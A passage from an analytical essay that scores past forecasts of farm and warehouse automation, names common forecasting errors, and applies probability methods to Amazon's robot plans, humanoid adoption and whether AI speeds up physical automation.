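| Gutelius and Theodore | 2019 | Employment: warehouse jobs keep rising | 5 | Right |
| Walmart | 2023 | Adoption: automation serves 65% of stores and handles 55% of online volume | 3 | Within about five points |
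| Elon Musk | 2025 | Adoption: several thousand Tesla humanoids do useful work | 1 | Not met |

In eight of the sixteen cases, machines arrived later or in smaller numbers than forecast. Counting the laundry forecast as one of the eight is a little harsh, because it gave only an even chance. Five forecasts were right or close. Of the other three, IFR's was too low, the Bureau's predicted a small fall in jobs but there was a large rise, and the orange forecast was coming true until disease reversed the trend. The sixteen cases are not a random sample, so five out of sixteen is not an estimate of how often such forecasts succeed.

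Dependence on a machine not yet proven in routine work separates the failed forecasts from the successful ones better than the length of the horizon does. The forecasts by Simon, Huffman, the surveyed researchers, Abundant Robotics and Musk all depended on such a machine, and all five failed. Among the successes, Walmart was installing equipment that already worked, and Zepp expected little to change. All five successes had horizons of six years or less, but Abundant and Musk missed dates only one or two years away.

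### Five errors

Mistaking a demonstration for a product explains three of the eight late arrivals. Huffman had seen good trial results, Abundant had a working prototype, and Musk had shown one on schedule. A demonstration does not test whether growers will replant their orchards or whether investors will pay for a production model. Even a machine in a working warehouse may not stay in use, as Amazon found with Blue Jay. Simon and the surveyed researchers were predicting only capability, so this error can't explain their forecasts.

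Extrapolating from the easiest crop produced the longest delay in the table. The Michigan State researchers expected other crops to follow tomatoes, tart cherries and prunes at a similar pace. Engineers and growers start where success is likely, so the crops not yet mechanized are harder on average than the ones already done. Warehouse forecasters were similarly tempted to extrapolate after robots learned to carry shelves. ABI forecast 4 million robots partly because it expected better vision to let them pick more kinds of products.

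Underrating dexterity was clearly the main error only in the laundry forecast and part of Simon's, though it is the error people mention most. Tractica's total consisted largely of tractors and drones, which don't need hands. Rare failures matter more than dexterity for the warehouse jobs that remain. In WFAE's *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new jobs* (2025), Karen Weise of the New York Times described visiting Amazon's most advanced warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana. Large parts of the building had almost no people, but many people still worked where robots could not yet do the job "efficiently or consistently".

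Leaving out cost and labor supply was probably the most damaging mistake in farm forecasts. The 1970 forecast did not account for the chance that workers would become plentiful again, and Sarig and colleagues wrongly expected them to become scarcer. Zepp considered both cost and labor supply, and his forecast held up.

The last error is to assume that when a machine can do a task, someone will lose a job. Forrester's *Why Automation May Not Mean Workforce Reductions* gives an example from outside farms and warehouses. In 2015 the research firm forecast that online ordering would eliminate the jobs of a million American business-to-business salespeople by 2020. There were 158,000 more of these jobs in 2020 than in 2012. Some of that growth may have come before the forecast, but there was no loss on the scale predicted. Forrester had assumed that online ordering would work as well for services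 as for goods, and it had not allowed for how fast business spending on services would grow. The Bureau's miss on freight laborers is a poor example of this error, because its method allows for growing demand.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Once a machine works and buyers want what it produces, adoption can be faster than cautious forecasters expect. IFR underestimated sales of logistics robots in 2016, when Amazon and others were already using them in large numbers. The witnesses who told Congress that ketchup would become a luxury without Mexican guest workers did so when engineers had nearly finished the tomato harvester. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were also too cautious about several digital tasks.

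*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes how writers on both sides distort the argument about long-range forecasts by listing a few that look prescient or a few embarrassing failures, depending on whether they trust such forecasts.

To avoid this bias, *The track record of futurists seems fine* scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were not famous just because their predictions came true. Scoring every chapter of the three Michigan State volumes would do the same for harvesting, and would also show whether the contributors were as confident as the one-sentence summary of their conclusions implies.

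### How other technology forecasts turned out

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate them, and fewer than half turned out to be good and timely. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the share was about 45%, although Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95% to come true. If they had given each one a 90% chance, their average Brier score would have been

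0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% every time. Their wording leaves some doubt about what they meant, but a reader who took "very likely" at face value would have been badly misled.

The forecasts about computers and communications were about 80% correct, compared with less than 50% for those in other fields. Albright suggested that steady improvements and falling costs were already visible in computing in 1967. Farm machinery had no comparable trend for forecasters to extend.

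Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. Ten senior Army scientists scored the accuracy of 81 forecasts for 2020 on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecasts came from five sources from the 1990s, including a novel. The average score was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles.

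Kott and Perconti's overall average of 0.76 looks much better than the record for harvesting, partly because of their scoring rule. They counted a forecast as true if any advanced country had a fully tested system, a product on sale or even an experimental system in use. A forecast of "an apple-picking robot by 2019" would have been correct under that rule, because Abundant's prototypes were picking apples in New Zealand that year. They chose the rule to keep technical progress separate from markets and politics, so it measures something close to capability.

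A stricter rule gives far lower scores. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. For the ten-year forecast made in 1970, that means between 1977 and 1983. Kott and Perconti report that about 38% of the forecasts with horizons of up to ten years passed this test, and only 14% of the longer ones.

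Two findings by Fye and colleagues count against the pattern in the table. Forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, though Fye and colleagues could not tell why from their data. Forecasters were also as likely to name a date too late as too early. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found the same balance in a study of 423 forecasts about technology, the economy, energy and other subjects.

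The second finding may be less reassuring than it seems, because Mullins measured timing errors from the date an event occurred. Events that still have not happened have no such date, so the longest delays are the hardest to include. This could explain part of the difference from the table, where late arrivals greatly outnumber early ones. The rest may be due to how the forecasts were selected or to real differences between fruit picking and, say, population growth.

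Muehlhauser doubts that anyone can learn much from these studies. Few of the original forecasters gave probabilities, and there is rarely a simple forecasting method to compare their forecasts with. Many forecasts were also too vague to score. One from 1964 was that automation would have advanced by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A scorer would have to decide how many services count as many and what makes a machine high-IQ.

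The studies agree that extending a measured trend tends to work better than asking experts for a date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 1995 textbook that plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that one would overtake the best human player in 1997. This method is harder to apply to apple-picking robots, because chess had one accepted measure and thirty years of data, while the robots have only a few success rates, measured in different ways in different orchards.

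### Starting from similar cases

Without a good trend to extrapolate, a forecaster can use reference-class forecasting, which starts from how similar past cases turned out and only then considers what is special about the new one. The hard part is deciding which cases are similar. Machines eventually took over about half of the crops on the postwar list at Davis, but none of the 50 harvesting robots in Bac's review reached the market.

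The Davis list can help predict whether some machine will harvest a crop within several decades, while Bac's review can help predict whether a particular robot will become a product. A robot's chance could still be above zero even though none of the 50 in Bac's review succeeded. If each had had a 6% chance, there would have been about a 5% chance that all 50 would fail. Many were also research projects that nobody was trying to sell.

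The five forecasts in the table that needed an unproven machine can serve as a reference class too. A simple correction for small samples, Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

starting probability = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2) = (0 + 1) / (5 + 2) ≈ 14%

This is only a rough starting point, because the five differ widely and include some famous failures. But it is more useful than a company's own timetable.

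### Correcting a forecast

A forecaster can correct a new prediction in five steps:

1. Split it into claims about capability, availability, adoption and employment, each with a place, a threshold and a date.
2. Find similar past cases for each claim and use their success rate as a starting probability.
3. Adjust that probability for known differences, such as a machine that already does routine paid work or a buyer who does not depend on a labor shortage.
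4. Combine the probabilities and add up the times.
5. Name results that should appear before the deadline, and update the forecast when they do.

Splitting the claim usually lowers the overall probability. Suppose a robot has an 80% chance of being able to do a job by 2029. If it can, the chance that a company sells one by 2031 is 70%, and if a company does, the chance that half the industry uses it by 2036 is 50%. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%. Someone who took the 80% as the chance of adoption would be far too confident. The effect on employment needs a separate estimate.

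The time estimates also need to include past forecasts that have not yet come true. The Michigan State forecast was for ten years, but 56 have passed and the final delay is still unknown. Leaving out such cases makes the average delay look too short, while treating them as permanent failures is too pessimistic. Statisticians handle the same problem in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the study ends.

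Suppose five forecasters each gave a machine ten years. Two of the machines arrived after 12 and 20 years, and three have still not arrived after 15, 30 and 56 years. The average wait for the two arrivals is 16 years. The standard method, known as Kaplan–Meier, instead multiplies the share of cases that survive each arrival:

S(t) = product of (1 − d / n)

Here S(t) is the share of machines still waiting after t years, d is the number that arrive at a given time, and n is the number still waiting just before it. At 12 years one of five machines arrived, which leaves 80%. The machine observed for only 15 years then dropped out, so at 20 years one of the remaining three arrived, which leaves 0.8 × 2/3, or 53%. More than half of such machines would therefore take longer than 20 years, although the known arrivals took 16 years on average.

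It also helps to state both an earliest and a latest date, as Brooks did for some of his predictions, so that the forecast can be proved wrong if the event happens either too early or too late.

### Amazon's plans to 2033

*Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, a repost of Weise's October 2025 New York Times report, describes internal Amazon documents that forecast the effect of robots on hiring. Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid more than 160,000 US hires by 2027. In 2024 executives had told the board they hoped to keep the US workforce from growing while selling twice as many products by 2033, which would avoid more than 600,000 hires. The robotics team's ultimate goal was to automate 75% of operations.

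Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one group inside the company. It did not publish a replacement forecast.

The 600,000 are people Amazon would otherwise have hired, not current employees who would lose their jobs. The headline *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) blurs this difference. Nobody can count people who were never hired, so the best claim to score is that Amazon's US workforce will be no larger than 1.2 million in 2033, with sales double those of 2024.

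That would require each worker to handle twice as much, an improvement of 8% a year for nine years. If staff numbers otherwise grew in step with sales, Amazon would be avoiding 1.2 million hires, not 600,000. The planners must therefore have assumed that some jobs do not grow with sales, or that other improvements would make the remaining hires unnecessary.

According to Amazon's figures, its Shreveport warehouse, which has a thousand robots, needed a quarter fewer workers in 2024 than it would have without automation, so output per worker was about 33% higher. Amazon expected the warehouse to need half as many workers in 2026 as it would without automation, which would double output per worker. It planned to copy the design in about 40 facilities by the end of 2027.

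Older buildings may gain less. At Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, Amazon expected new equipment to process 10% more items with up to 1,200 fewer people, out of about 4,000. Output per worker would rise by at most

1.10 / (2,800 / 4,000) − 1 = 57%

If productivity rose by 57% across Amazon's whole US workforce while sales doubled, the company would need about 330,000 more employees, an increase of 27%. The robots would still save a great deal of labor, but the forecast of a flat workforce would be wrong.

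Amazon has the advantage of owning the warehouses, building many of its own robots and extending systems that already work, much as Walmart did. According to the documents, the plan would cost less than $10 billion and is expected to save $12.6 billion between 2025 and 2027, so the investment does not depend on a shortage of workers. But the last tasks to automate will probably be the hardest, and the savings are Amazon's own estimates. Fortune also reports an interviewee's view that even a heavily automated warehouse "could have a thousand [employees] or more", because more orders create more errors for people to fix.

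A reasonable estimate might give Shreveport a 60% chance of halving its labor needs by the end of 2027. If it does, Amazon might have a 50% chance of doubling output per worker across the country by 2033, and if it does not, perhaps 15%. The overall probability is then

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 36%

These are judgments, and someone who knew Amazon's internal results could improve on them. The workforce could also stay flat for reasons other than robots, such as slower sales or contractors doing more of the work, and that would not confirm the forecast.

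### Delivery stations and humanoids

Amazon's delivery stations, where workers sort parcels for the last part of the journey, are still mostly manual. *Amazon eyes 'fully automated' delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) describes Project Tetromino, an internal plan that Business Insider found in a leaked document. Amazon might use technology from Boxbot, a California start-up whose conveyors and storage trays put parcels in loading order. The document reportedly proposes spending $103 million on a pilot site in 2028, then opening five more sites in 2029 and ten in 2030.

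An Amazon spokesperson told GeekWire that the reported details were inaccurate and did not reflect current plans. The document is therefore weak evidence of what Amazon intends, but its dates are still useful as an exercise.

Boxbot says it has already installed working systems for parcel companies and others, so parts of the technology exist. The test for a "fully automated" station should be stricter, such as nobody handling parcels between unloading and departure except to fix errors. A 50% chance that a pilot opens by the end of 2028 seems fair for a company that tests many ideas and drops some of them. The other fifteen sites would follow so quickly that Amazon would have little time to learn from the pilot. If the chance of opening all fifteen on time is 20% once the pilot has opened, the chance of meeting the whole schedule is only 10%. Even meeting it would not show wide adoption,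 since sixteen stations would be about 3% of the network if Amazon had, for example, 500 delivery stations.

GXO's plan to use up to 1,000 humanoid robots is harder to score, because "up to" would allow ten. A forecaster could replace it with a claim that at least 500 humanoids will do routine paid work in GXO's warehouses by the end of 2030. There might be a 60% chance that a humanoid can do one warehouse job with few enough failures, a 70% chance that it then costs less than a worker or a simpler robot, and a 50% chance that GXO then installs 500. Multiplying these gives 21%, somewhat above the 14% from past forecasts that needed an unproven machine. The difference allows for how quickly robots are improving.

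### Whether AI breaks the pattern

All these estimates assume that the past is still a useful guide, but there is a serious case that it no longer is. Engineers designed earlier harvesters for one crop at a time, so twelve years of work on tomatoes did little to help with lettuce. General robot models can apply training from one task to another. If a robot that picks apples needed only a few days of practice to pick peaches, a history of separate, decade-long projects would be the wrong reference class. Results from 2026 show fast progress on a wide range of tasks, including some in a real factory.

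AI can also speed up the engineering, as it did with Blue Jay. Once a company has bought the robots, it can improve all of them with a software update, whereas a grower in 1970 had to buy another machine.

Brooks thinks people make this argument about every new technology. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, separates four processes that forecasters often confuse:

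- A new research idea takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Major improvements may then appear every six months or so.
- Hype can spread within months, and often fades when something newer comes along.
- Deployment at scale typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale.

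His main hardware example is the self-driving car. He saw a talk about one driving on a freeway near Munich in 1987, rode in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis in 2012, and says that Waymo can now operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. He says that improvements do come quickly after a breakthrough, but that people mistake this speed for the speed of the whole process.

A reader asked whether these periods were getting shorter, perhaps to ten years. Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different mistake" and that there was no reason to assume an exception. His reply is weak because he chose the examples himself, and some machines have spread much faster than he allows. California growers switched to the tomato harvester within about five years of the first large sales, and Amazon had a million robots 13 years after buying Kiva. But each case involved a single crop or company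 with a strong reason to change, and other growers and warehouses moved more slowly.

Faster research also shortens only part of the delay. Suppose a machine needs 12 years of development and 5 of adoption, as the tomato harvester did. If AI cut development to 3 years, most of the industry would be using the machine after 8 years instead of 17, a reduction of about half. If adoption takes 20 years, as Brooks would expect, the same speedup would cut the total from 32 years to 23, a reduction of just over a quarter.

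Better control directly corrects only one of the five errors, underrating dexterity. It also narrows the gap between hard crops and easy ones. But it does not lengthen a six-week harvest season or guarantee that a buyer will accept fruit without stems. So forecasts could now underestimate capability while still overestimating adoption.

Production limits matter most for humanoids. The United States has about 2.8 million stockers and order fillers. If each humanoid worked two shifts and did as much as a person on each, replacing them all would take 1.4 million robots. Makers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids worldwide in 2025. If sales doubled every year and every robot went to this one job, cumulative sales would pass 1.4 million in 2032. At 50% growth a year, they would pass it in 2036. At either rate, there would be too few humanoids to replace all these workers by 2030, but there could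 be enough later in the 2030s. Production limits wheeled robots and ordinary robot arms less, because factories already make many more of them. GeekWire reported that Amazon planned to more than double its fleet of robot arms in 2026.

### Evidence that would favor each side

The best evidence for a break with the past would be a robot that moves to a new crop or product range without years of extra engineering, and then does routine paid work for several seasons. Its developers would need to publish the number of attempts, the failures that people had to fix, and the cost per item. More videos or higher benchmark scores would support only the claim about capability. Robots beginning to arrive earlier than independent forecasters predicted would also be evidence, since that has rarely happened with physical tasks.

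The old pattern would seem more likely to hold if general models kept improving in tests while companies withdrew the robots after short deployments, or if each new crop still needed its own gripper, its own data and several years of field trials. Amazon's progress by the end of 2027 will also be evidence, but mostly about how well a proven design can be extended. Slow progress there would therefore weaken the optimists' case more than fast progress would weaken the skeptics' case.

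Forecasters can decide in advance how much a result should change their minds. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI has broken the pattern. The test is whether, by the end of 2029, a fruit-picking robot moves to a second crop within a year and matches the cost of hand picking there. That person might expect a robot to pass with 70% probability if the pattern has broken and 20% if it has not. A pass would then raise the 30% to

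(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 60%

and a failure would lower it to about 14%.
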